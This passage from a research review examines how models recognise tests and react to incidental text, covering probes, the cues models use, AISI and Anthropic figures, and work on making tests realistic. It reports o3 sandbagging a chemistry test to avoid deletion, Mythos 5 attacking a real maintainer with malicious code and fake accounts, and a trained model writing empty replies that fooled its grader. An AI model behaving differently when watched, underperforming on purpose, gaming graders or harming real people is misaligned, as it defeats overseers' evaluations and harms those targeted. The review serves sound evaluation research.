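| Llama 3 8B | 0.678 | 0.728 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.676 | 0.730 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.657 | 0.696 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.666 | 0.758 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.670 | 0.760 |

Every base model borrowed more than people did, and instruction tuning reduced the borrowing at every size. Among the base models, borrowing fell slightly as Gemma grew, to 0.687 at 27 billion parameters, but it did not fall in Llama beyond 3 billion. The decline with size is the opposite of the trend for dialect prejudice, though a model can repeat words without inferring anything about the person who used them.

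Although instruction tuning reduced some kinds of matching, it made models match the other speaker's use of proper nouns more closely. The tuned models scored about 0.04 to 0.06, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for the base models. This increase may be desirable, because an assistant has good reason to repeat the names in a user's question.

Post-training can therefore weaken a cue's influence in the situations it covers but leave that influence intact, or even strengthen it, elsewhere. A test of whether post-training has removed a bias should use a format that the training did not include, as Kondapally and colleagues did by placing the two versions of a tweet side by side.

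## Whether models recognise tests, and from which cues

A multiple-choice layout, an invented company name or an oddly tidy request can reveal that a prompt is a test, even if the test's writers didn't intend it to. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. It matters because developers use tests to decide whether a model is safe to release. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results overstate how well it will behave with real users.

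A common way to measure whether models recognise tests comes from Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They showed models transcripts of tests and of real use, and asked after each one whether the interaction had been an evaluation. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, reports their results as an AUROC of about 0.83 for leading models and 0.92 for people. The human figure may depend on the kind of transcript, because Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, report 0.819 for people in a study that used only chat conversations.

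An AUROC of 0.83 still leaves many errors. If the scores for tests and real conversations follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with this AUROC can flag 75% of tests while wrongly flagging 25% of real conversations. If 10% of prompts are tests, as in the earlier example, three quarters of the prompts it flags come from real users. The models also had to answer a direct question, so the figure doesn't measure how often they suspect a test without being asked.

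### The reported power law

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, looked for the same distinction inside 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They took about 200 short prompts, some suggesting a test and some suggesting ordinary use, and subtracted a model's average activations on one kind from its average on the other. This gave a direction $v$ at each layer of the network. To score a new prompt of $T$ tokens, they measured how far its activations $a_t$ pointed in that direction:

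$$s = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t \cdot v$$

They tested these probes on 400 labelled prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a collection of questions about what models know of their own circumstances, and kept each model's best layer. Their measure of awareness is the distance of the AUROC from chance. They report that it follows a power law in the number of parameters $N$, which means that for some constants $a$ and $b$

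$$|\mathrm{AUROC} - 0.5| \approx a N^{b}$$

Under such a law, each tenfold increase in size multiplies the distance by the same factor. Chaudhary and colleagues don't report $a$, $b$ or how well the curve fits. The law must break down at some size, because the distance can't exceed 0.5. For example, if the distance were 0.1 at 1 billion parameters and 0.2 at 10 billion, it would reach that limit at about 210 billion. The law is therefore a poor basis for forecasting awareness in much larger models, which is one of the uses the researchers propose.

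The trend of awareness rising with model size also has exceptions, such as Gemma 3 27B, which departed from its family's trend. The researchers left the Qwen2.5 models out of the main analysis because their awareness did not rise with size and peaked at unusual layers. They suspect that Qwen models had seen some test material in training, which is plausible, but removing a family that breaks a trend makes the trend look more general than it is. Above 27 billion parameters, the curve includes only one model, Llama 3.1 70B. The template around the prompt also affected scores, with GPT-OSS-20B scoring substantially higher with its default chat template than with two others. Keeping each model's best layer also favours large models, because they have more layers to choose from, although with 400 prompts this alone should produce a distance of less than 0.1.

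The trend is shallower in models' answers. Nayan and colleagues gave the chat transcripts to 37 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, from seven families. AUROC rose by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in size, and the best model, Qwen3-14B, reached 0.714. Instruction tuning added between 0.05 and 0.17 within a family, as much as the size trend predicts for a model 5 to 270 times larger. Letting the Qwen3 models reason before they answered made no reliable difference.

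Part of the gain from instruction tuning may reflect better question answering, since a base model can hold the information and still answer questions about it poorly. Heidari and colleagues instead used probes to examine the internals of saved copies of Olmo 3 from successive stages of training. The probes could already separate tests from ordinary prompts in the base models. The separation improved after supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off. The share of replies with even a faint sign of test awareness also rose.

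| Training stage | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Reasoning training | 3.2% | 6.1% |

The models therefore learn at least part of the distinction in pretraining, while fine-tuning sharpens it and makes them more likely to mention it. Olmo's base models had some preparation for following instructions, so these figures may overstate the contribution of raw internet text.

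### The format objection

Devbunova argues that most probes for evaluation awareness detect a test's format. Researchers usually train them on benchmark questions and casual chat, which differ in format as well as purpose, so a probe can succeed by learning the format alone. Devbunova separated the two by building four sets of prompts, one for each combination of purpose and format.

The tests in benchmark format came from three standard benchmarks, and the casual real requests came from shared ChatGPT conversations. A language model rewrote the casual requests to produce real requests in benchmark format. It might turn "how many packs of 12 pens do I need for 100?" into a formal question with four lettered options. The tests in casual form were opening lines from a dataset of dialogues for testing conversational reasoning. Devbunova trained one probe only on the usual contrast between benchmark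 questions and casual chat. She trained a second, "paired" probe on all four sets, so format no longer predicted the label. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests in casual form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real requests in casual form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

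The standard probe's classifications followed the prompts' format almost perfectly, regardless of their purpose. Length doesn't explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the standard probe's two training sets. Formal tone doesn't explain it either, since almost all real requests were still classified as real when rewritten in academic language without the rigid layout. Both probes also classified every prompt from two well-known safety benchmarks as ordinary use.

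The experiment used only linear probes on a single model, Llama 3.1 8B, and some of the data are stand-ins. The paired probe classified every opening line from a dialogue dataset as a test, though such lines contain little to suggest one. The probe may have learned to recognise the four sources, for instance by the style of the model that rewrote the real requests, because its own test prompts came from the same sources. The 7.2% figure shows that the model's activations contain something beyond layout that separates these sets, but not that this is a general concept of being tested.

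Devbunova's result undermines the interpretation of the power law as evidence that larger models better understand when someone is testing them, because the same curve could appear if larger models only represented format more cleanly. It doesn't refute the power law itself, which comes from a different set of training prompts and concerns a range of model sizes. To decide between the two interpretations, researchers would need to repeat the size comparison with format and purpose separated.

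Nayan and colleagues ran Devbunova's controlled prompts on 32 models and scored the models' own judgements of whether each prompt was a test. The best AUROC was only 0.622. Llama 3.1 8B's AUROC fell from 0.644 on chat transcripts to 0.491 on the controlled prompts, and Gemma 2 9B's fell from 0.676 to 0.508, because both models tended to call anything in benchmark format a test. A model's score on the chat transcripts did not predict its score on the controlled prompts.

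Relying on format can be reasonable, because few people write everyday questions with four lettered options, so that layout is usually good evidence of a test. Devbunova's rewritten requests break this usual correlation between format and testing. The objection therefore counts against calling the signal an understanding of purpose, but it supports the idea that models treat an unintended cue as evidence about the situation.

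### The reasons that models give

Singh and Chaudhary asked six small models to classify prompts as tests or real use and to explain each decision. In the models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, format and artificial names made up over 90% of the stated reasons. In the 12- and 14-billion-parameter models, their share fell to about 60%, while memory of known benchmarks and reasoning about the prompt's purpose rose to about 35%. A larger language model sorted the explanations and agreed with human annotators 93% of the time.

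A stated reason may not be the real one. A larger model could decide from the layout just as a smaller one does, and then write a more sophisticated explanation. Singh and Chaudhary therefore also used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each token contributed to the decision. If $x_i$ is the list of numbers that represents token $i$, and $F$ is the difference between the model's raw scores for the answers "Evaluation" and "Deployment", the contribution is approximately

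$$\mathrm{IG}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{1}{50}\sum_{k=1}^{50} \nabla_{x_i} F\!\left(\tfrac{k}{50}\,x\right)$$

The method scales the whole prompt up from zero in 50 steps and averages how strongly $F$ responds to each token along the way. The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total in Phi-3 Mini and about 45% in the larger Phi-3 Medium. This is consistent with the larger model relying less on a few telltale words and more on the prompt as a whole, but it is only one pair of models, and a spread-out signal needn't come from reasoning about the prompt's purpose.

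In a more direct check, a language model rewrote the prompts to remove the telltale words. This flipped 46.5 to 59.5% of the classifications from "test" to "real use" in the three smallest models, and 39 to 48% in the three larger ones. The larger models depended somewhat less on wording, but still heavily. None of the six has more than 14 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue in frontier models.

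### Recognition in frontier models

The clearest figures for recent commercial models come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release. Anthropic published them in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report released with the model. AISI placed each model in simulated scenarios where it could sabotage safety research. It then asked the models to identify which of two conversations was a test, and to judge whether a single conversation was one. It also counted how often the models mentioned being tested unprompted.

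| Model | Picks the test out of two | Recognises a single test | Mentions a test unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 15% | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72% | 12.5% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 45.5% | 2.3% |

Guessing would score 50% in the first column. The second column is harder to interpret without knowing how often each model called real conversations tests, because Opus 4.6 may just be more inclined to call any conversation a test. Still, Opus 4.6 was the best of the three at recognising tests and the least likely to mention them, so anyone who judged awareness by what the models said would have concluded that test awareness had fallen.

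An earlier AISI report, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), found that a preview version of Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test less often than Sonnet 4.5 did. With reasoning turned on, the Opus preview did so in 17.1% of cases, compared with 36.3% for Sonnet. With reasoning off, the figures were 12.7% and 26.5%. When asked directly, however, the Opus preview was as good as Sonnet at telling tests from real use, or slightly better. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning.

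How often a model says it suspects a test also depends on the scenario. Apollo Research, another outside tester, saw this so often in an early version of Opus 4.6 that it declined to give a formal assessment of the model, although AISI's figure for that model was only 2.3%. Models therefore need to be compared on the same scenarios, and even then the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

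Anthropic's report describes one cue, the layout of a published test, that Opus 4.6 probably learned from training text. In December 2024, researchers published an experiment in which fictional instructions told a Claude model to dismiss concerns about animal welfare, in the interests of a company called Jones Foods. An early version of Opus 4.6 received a question about animal welfare, laid out like the prompts in that experiment but without the instructions. It sometimes referred to the missing instructions. The final version rarely did this, but a tool that describes a model's activations in words still produced mentions of Jones Foods. Newer training text is likely to contain more published tests, so this kind of recognition could become more common even if models got no better at reasoning about a prompt's purpose.

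Faults in a test can also reveal that it is a test. Anthropic monitored internal features linked to test awareness while training Opus 4.6. One class of these features was active for relevant reasons in about one in 1,000 reinforcement learning transcripts. In some of these transcripts, the model encountered an empty database or a false theorem and considered whether the problem was there to test it, although a real user could also supply an empty database.

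### Changing one cue at a time

Adding or removing a single cue gives better evidence of its influence than asking a model to explain itself. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) tested four models in six languages by placing short notes before otherwise identical prompts. On harmful prompts, a note announcing a safety evaluation had about twice the average effect of one that implied an evaluation without using words such as "test" (13.8 against 7.1, each compared with a note implying ordinary use). On harmless prompts, the effects were a quarter to a third as large. The models therefore responded to implied as well as explicit mentions of a test, though both notes were deliberate statements rather than accidental features of the prompts.

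Nayan and colleagues tested 35 open models on 200 harmful requests, with and without similar notes. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when a note said that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when a note said that the situation was real. If models behaved well only because they recognised a test, the note saying that the situation was real should have raised compliance. Both notes may instead have made the models more careful by suggesting that the answer mattered.

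The results again depended on the scorer. With a language model as judge, 21 of the 140 combinations of model and note showed a significant effect, but only one did with a simple keyword search.

Small changes in wording can also make a model worse at recognising tests, even when it still contains the information needed to recognise them. Nayan and colleagues paraphrased questions that ask a model whether it is being tested, choosing the best of three neutral versions. Accuracy fell significantly in 13 of 36 models. Across the rewrites, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%, yet a probe trained on the original questions could still separate tests from real use with an AUROC of at least 0.98. The probe was trained on the same dataset, so it may have relied on topics that the rewrites left unchanged.

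For longer interactions, Souly and colleagues distinguish cues in the task, such as a request to weaken another model's instinct for self-preservation, from cues in the environment, such as a file system that returns suspiciously convenient results. Their tests use Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model plays the user and makes up the output of any software the tested model tries to run. They built a version that imitates Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and gave it summaries of real coding jobs from AISI staff. Because the tasks matched real ones, any remaining difference from real use had to come from the environment.

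Most models then did no better than chance at telling the simulated sessions from the real ones, and the best reached 62%. When the same simulated environment included an opportunity for sabotage, the models could again tell it was a test. Their explanations often mentioned that the situation was sensitive and high-stakes. Better simulation can't remove that cue, because the dangerous situations that testers care about rarely occur in ordinary use.

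### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The best-known cases of models changing their behaviour in tests involve explicit information about the test. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3, while taking a chemistry test, found a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the right answers but submitted enough wrong ones to fail. This is strong evidence that a model can underperform on purpose, but o3 got both the fact of the test and a reason to fail from the note, so it didn't have to infer anything from layout or tone.

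Researchers study recognition itself by trying to suppress it inside the model. Hua and colleagues (*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, 2025) trained a model to behave differently when it detected an evaluation, then suppressed that behaviour by removing a direction they had found in the model's activations. This shows that the method can work when recognition affects behaviour, but in this case the researchers had trained that effect into the model themselves.

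Anthropic applied the same approach to Opus 4.6, in which it had not deliberately created such a link. It suppressed four directions related to testing and fiction, and compared the effects with those of suppressing random directions. Suppressing the contrast between undergoing testing and having a conversation had a moderate effect, reducing voiced awareness and increasing misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator. The other three directions had much smaller effects. Misbehaviour stayed near zero in tests of blackmail, framing someone for a crime and sabotaging research, whichever direction Anthropic suppressed.

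The increase has at least two possible explanations. Opus 4.6 may help with misuse more often when it doesn't register a possible test, in which case Anthropic's ordinary results are too favourable. Or checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, in which case it would also run that check on a real criminal's request. The near-zero results are also less reassuring because suppression seems to have been incomplete. In the blackmail test, it almost eliminated voiced awareness, but the tool that puts activations into words still found signs of awareness in a fairly high share of transcripts.

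Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, showed the opposite effect. When Nayan and colleagues pushed its activations toward "evaluation", the success rate of harmful requests rose by 7.5 percentage points. Pushing them toward "deployment" lowered it by the same amount, and random directions had no such effect. Recognising a test therefore doesn't always make a model more careful, and may make it less likely to refuse a dangerous request because it treats the request as an exercise.

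Heidari and colleagues found a similarly weak link between what a model represents and what it writes. The probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the reply would mention a test, with a rank correlation below 0.19 at every layer of all six models. But when they pushed activations toward the probe's "evaluation" side, the steered models mentioned tests more often. The probe's direction can therefore influence the output, even though normal variation along it from prompt to prompt has little effect.

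### Mistaking real people for part of a test

In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. In its reasoning, it called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines where this belief came from and whether it caused the attack.

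One source was a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the project, from which Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent. But a human programmer who uses such assistants would have the same file. Since the file is about equally likely whether the maintainer is real or simulated, it should barely change the odds of a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, and all of them favoured a simulation, whereas random errors would have pointed in both directions.

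To test whether the belief mattered, they returned to the point just before the attack and edited the summary the model was using as its memory. They inserted up to 16 details indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, then let the model continue in a fully simulated setting. When asked separately about the maintainer, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, with about four details inserted, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. Adding a section that told it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

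The model therefore did not have to mistakenly believe it was in a simulation to attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model adopts whatever conclusion lets it continue the task. Five other recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that attacking would cause harm.

The seventh model they compared, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. Its reasoning more often raised the possibility of an alignment test, which the researchers think may partly explain the improvement. This suggests that the effect of recognising a test depends on the kind of test a model thinks it is in. An attack seems harmless if the model believes its targets are simulated, but unwise if it believes someone is watching for bad behaviour. A single score for evaluation awareness would combine these two beliefs. The researchers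 left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it suspected a simulation too often for the results to be informative.

### Replies the model did not write

Many safety tests use a prefill, a passage that the tester inserts into the conversation as if the model had written it. For example, a tester might insert the first steps of a harmful plan to see whether the model continues it. The tester wants the model to treat the passage as its own, so any sign that the model didn't write it is an unintended cue.

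In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues tested whether models recognise replies they didn't write. They took choices where a model consistently preferred one of two options, inserted replies favouring the other option, and asked the model whether its earlier messages were its own. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9 to 35% of the inserted replies, depending on the method of insertion, and never flagged a genuine reply as inserted.

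The models also often returned to their usual preference without mentioning a problem. A mismatch in style mainly affected whether a model said the prefilled reply was not its own, while a mismatch in preference mainly affected whether it returned to its usual preference. Matching the model's style would therefore make a prefill harder to detect but might not make the model accept it. In records of longer programming tasks, hidden formatting quirks also affected whether models said the inserted steps were not their own.

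### Making tests harder to recognise

Testers can try to remove the cues. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, added a refinement step to Petri. The model running the test drafts several versions of each move. A copy of the model under test then criticises the drafts, suggests how to make them look more like real use, and picks the most convincing one. To measure the result, the researchers showed the model under test pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use. The table gives the share of pairs in which it judged the test more realistic. If it couldn't tell them apart, the figure would be 50%.

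| Model under test | Ordinary Petri | With refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

Even after the improvement, most tests are still easy to recognise, especially for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Because copies of the same model choose the drafts and judge the finished transcripts, part of the gain may come from selecting drafts that match that model's standard of realism. Voiced awareness of being tested also fell, which supports the result, although GPT-5.5 had rarely voiced any before.

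Ahlqvist and colleagues also ran models inside the software programmers use, with its normal instructions and tools. In coding tests, this raised Sonnet 4.6 from 9% to 21%, but the four other models reached only 2 or 3%. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone.

Refining the tests to make them more realistic took about as much computing power as extending ordinary tests from 30 turns to 235. The refined tests also drifted further from the behaviour the testers wanted to examine. GPT-5.5 caused the most drift because only about 9% of its criticisms took the purpose of the test into account, compared with 49% of those from Opus 4.8. Using the same computing power for more attempts produced less realistic tests but exposed more bad behaviour.

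The requests in more realistic tests are also different. A request in an ordinary Petri test might state a harmful aim openly and be refused, while one in a refined test hides the harm in routine work. Sonnet 4.6 behaved worse in the refined tests and GPT-5.5 behaved better. Because the requests differed, these changes can't be attributed to reduced test awareness alone.

Singh and Chaudhary combined prompt editing with altering activations in their six small models. The combination changed 70.6% of classifications from "test" to "real use", compared with 48.2% for editing alone and 27.0% for altering activations alone. The experiment measured only how the models classified prompts, so it leaves open whether they would also respond to those prompts as they do to real ones. Altering activations also requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack.

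O'Brien recommends giving independent testers that access, keeping models' written reasoning readable, and monitoring models after release. Readable reasoning helps only when a model writes down its suspicions, which Opus 4.6 seldom did in AISI's scenarios. Monitoring real use avoids the problem of unrealistic tests, but it reveals bad behaviour only after users have encountered it.

Järviniemi and colleagues also advise testers to treat bad behaviour as evidence of a fault even when the model's output describes the situation as a simulation. Mythos 5 produced output of this kind while it was attacking a real person.

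## Attacks and distractions that exploit incidental text

Unlike a user who makes typos, an attacker can search for the text most likely to make a model fail. Stronger models generally handle irrelevant text better than weaker ones, but even the best lose accuracy when that text looks useful. Automated grading is a partial exception, because some large models accept empty answers far more often than smaller models from the same family. Size alone does not reliably protect a model against text that an attacker has optimised.

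### Irrelevant sentences in arithmetic problems

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 school arithmetic problems. In the pens question, the added sentence might give the number of kilometres the shopkeeper cycles to work. They varied whether the sentence was on topic, whether it mentioned people related to those in the problem, and whether its number was similar in size to the others. They checked by hand that the right answer stayed the same.

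Codex and GPT-3.5 lost a lot of accuracy under every prompting method. Of the problems that a method solved in their original form, it solved at most 18% consistently across all kinds of irrelevant sentence. Let $B$ be the set of original problems and $P(b)$ the altered versions of problem $b$. The measure behind this figure is

$$\text{macro accuracy} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\;\prod_{p\in P(b)} \mathbf{1}[\text{the answer to } p \text{ is right}]$$

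This standard is very strict because a single mistake on any version of a problem makes the problem's product zero. A model with a 96% chance of getting each of 40 versions right would get all 40 right only 20% of the time if its errors were independent.

The models could often solve the altered problems. When the researchers sampled 20 answers to each one, at least one was right 99.7% of the time. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information helped. Added sentences caused more errors when they shared words with the problem, while the size of the added number made little difference. One possible reason for the errors is that exam writers seldom include a useless number, so a model trained on exams could learn to use every number in a problem. The experiment doesn't distinguish this explanation from simple confusion between similar phrases.

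This weakness has largely disappeared in more recent models. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave the hardest of these problems to Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3, and accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned. The problems had been public for two years by then, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

Irrelevant text can also affect a model without changing its answer. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) measured the score that models gave to the correct next token, with and without irrelevant sentences or random tokens before the prompt. The added text slightly lowered the score in every model except the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. But a sentence on a related topic could help. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football". Its leading answers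 included "Spanish" after a sentence about the language of Russia, which gave no facts about Argentina but showed what kind of statement to expect.

### Distraction during longer reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives them more chances both to dismiss an irrelevant detail and to use it. Gema and colleagues tested this with trivial counting questions whose answer was always two, such as how many fruits someone has if they have an apple and an orange. They inserted one to five irrelevant mathematical statements or pieces of computer code between the description and the question.

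The experiments varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In one, the prompt specified how much the model should reason. In the other, the model decided, and the shortest of its five answers to each question was compared with the longest. Claude Opus 4 got almost everything right without extended reasoning, but when it was told to reason at length, its accuracy fell to about 85–90% with mathematical distractors and about 80% with code. OpenAI's o3 was much more stable, and with code its accuracy rose as it reasoned for longer.

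DeepSeek R1 had the largest drop in accuracy, from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest when there were five mathematical distractors. However, this happened only when the researchers did not set the answer length. The model may have written more because it was already failing to solve the problem, in which case the extra length did not cause the errors. The results for Opus 4 are better evidence that reasoning itself did harm, because its accuracy also fell when the researchers set the length.

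Distractors lowered accuracy substantially only when they resembled part of the task. Passages about philosophy, cognitive biases or AI alignment lowered it by at most about two percentage points. In their written reasoning, the models often tried to use every detail in the prompt, which is sensible when a user has included only what matters. The newer Claude models were harder to distract. Claude Sonnet 3.7 got worse with longer reasoning when the prompt contained a single mathematical distractor, while the Claude 4 models did so only when it contained several.

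Familiar wording caused a different kind of error. When Gema and colleagues worded the same trivial questions like famous paradoxes, the models tended to treat them as difficult. For a fixed amount of reasoning, o3 did better with more distractors, perhaps because they made the paradox harder to recognise. In the altered surgeon riddle, wording familiar from pretraining similarly prompts an answer that no longer fits.

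### Unrelated sentences chosen to cause errors

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for sentences that mislead reasoning models when added to mathematics problems. To save computing power, they ran the search on DeepSeek V3, a weaker model, and then tested the altered problems on DeepSeek R1. Of 574 altered problems that V3 got wrong, R1 also seemed to get 114 wrong. When the researchers checked these by hand, only 60% had kept their original meaning, and R1's answer was wrong on about 80% of those. The true transfer rate was therefore nearer 10% than 20%.

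They then took three sentences that could follow any problem and tested them on 225 further problems. They also tested a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs. The table gives each model's error rate as a multiple of its rate on the unaltered problems.

| Added sentence | DeepSeek R1 | Distilled 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| General advice | 1.7 times | 1.94 times |
| Unrelated trivia | 1.0 times | 1.24 times |
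| Suggestion of a wrong answer | 2.0 times | 1.24 times |
| Error with any of the three | 3.0 times | 2.83 times |

The last row is the source of the paper's headline claim that the sentences triple the chance of an error. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, and the distilled model's from about 2.8% to 8.0%. But that row counts a problem as failed if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer, so the model had three chances to fail. If 1.5% is R1's error rate on a single attempt and its errors are independent, three attempts at the original problem would produce at least one error 4.4% of the time. The same calculation gives 8.2% for the distilled model. Errors usually cluster on hard problems, which would lower both estimates, but much of the tripling could still come from the extra attempts.

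The rows for single sentences are more informative and show a weaker effect. Trivia did not raise R1's error rate, although according to the abstract it more than doubles the chance of an error. Suggesting a wrong answer doubled R1's error rate, but only from about three errors to about seven on 225 problems. The suggestion is also a claim about the answer, not just incidental text, so a model might reasonably consider it.

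Replies were also longer with the sentences added. R1's reply was more than 1.5 times its original length in 28% of cases, compared with 42% for the distilled model, 26% for OpenAI's o1 and 17% for o3-mini. But reply length also varies between runs of the same prompt, and Rajeev and colleagues give no comparable figures for repeated runs of the unaltered problems.

### Distractors in realistic tasks

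Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven reasoning models from 2025 on 11 datasets covering document search, reasoning, alignment and tool use. They added a random document, an unrelated chat history, or a "hard negative", which is a passage a language model wrote to resemble useful material for that question.

They averaged the 11 scores with a harmonic mean, $n / \sum (1/x_i)$, which heavily weights the lowest score. With look-alike passages, the weakest model's score on one test of tool use fell from 10.2% to 0.8%, which alone was enough to drag its average down. The last column below shows the loss recalculated from the same scores with an ordinary mean.

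| Model | Clean score | Loss with random document | Loss with look-alike passage | Same loss, ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8% | 9.0% | 38.3% | 29% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 72.4% | 25.3% | 34.2% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0% | 15.1% | 30.3% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6% | 7.6% | 35.4% | 26% |
| Qwen3 30B | 58.8% | 15.2% | 40.5% | 36% |
| Qwen3 4B | 58.4% | 22.6% | 43.9% | 36% |
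| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 32.4% | 64.2% | 80.6% | 45% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that a strong clean score doesn't guarantee robustness. This is true among the top four models, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had both the highest clean score and the largest loss from look-alike passages. But all four lost a smaller share than the three weaker models, so stronger models still tended to be more robust. The two Qwen3 models are the closest comparison within a family. The larger one lost less with random documents and about the same with look-alike passages. But it uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, so the difference in effective size is smaller than it seems.

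The paper also claims that random text is enough to make models misaligned, but its main examples come from the look-alike passages. On BBQ, a test of social bias, those passages lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 94.0% to 60.5% and DeepSeek R1's from 93.0% to 33.7%. With random documents, the two models still scored 90% and 87%. The look-alike passages are much closer to an attack than to incidental text, because a language model wrote each one to mislead the reader about a particular question.

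Passages that were more similar to the question led to longer reasoning and lower accuracy, which agrees with Gema and colleagues' finding that distractors work best when they look relevant. Giving models tools such as a search engine improved results on clean questions but worsened them when the prompt contained distractors. Lee and colleagues attribute this partly to errors in early steps that later steps build on.

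Later training increased or reduced the models' sensitivity, depending on the method. Fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on examples with distractors lowered its average score on the look-alike test from 24.6 to 16.7. Reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers raised it to 31.5, and adding a reward for picking out the useful information raised it to 33.4. The 30-billion-parameter model gained less, going from 41.6 to 44.4 with both rewards.

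### Graders that accept empty answers

A language model used as a judge avoids the errors of rigid scoring but can make others. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that occurred when Qwen2.5-72B graded another model during reinforcement learning. The model being trained stopped solving problems and wrote only a phrase that might introduce a solution. The grader marked about 90% of these replies as correct, even though it had the right answers for comparison.

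The researchers then tested ten empty replies, either bare symbols or phrases that introduce a solution without giving one. Each grader received a question, the correct answer and the reply, and judged whether the reply matched the correct answer. The table shows how often the graders accepted these replies, averaged over all ten.

| Grader | Multi-subject questions | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
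|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.2% | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 62.3% | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 55.0% | 83.0% | 79.1% | 85.6% | 82.0% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 76.6% | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 20.2% | 21.5% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7% | 2.6% | 4.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% |

The first two columns cover general questions, and the others cover mathematics from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to olympiad level (AIME). The larger Qwen model was much easier to fool on all five datasets. In the LLaMA family the difference was smaller, and it reversed on NaturalReasoning. o1 and Claude had low rates on the multi-subject questions, but o1 accepted 17.6% of empty replies on GSM8K and Claude accepted over a quarter on MATH and AIME.

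Even within Qwen2.5, the error rate did not rise steadily with size.

| Qwen2.5 size | Acceptance of empty replies | Agreement with human markers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | Lowest of all sizes | 0.10 |
| 1.5 and 3 billion | Much higher | 0.83 and 0.82 |
| 7 and 14 billion | Low again | 0.80 and 0.88 |
| 32 and 72 billion | High again | 0.88 and 0.88 |

Agreement is Cohen's kappa on ordinary replies, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The smallest model's resistance to empty replies means little, because it could hardly grade at all. The 72-billion-parameter model agreed with people as well as the 14-billion-parameter one did, so checking ordinary replies would not have exposed the problem.

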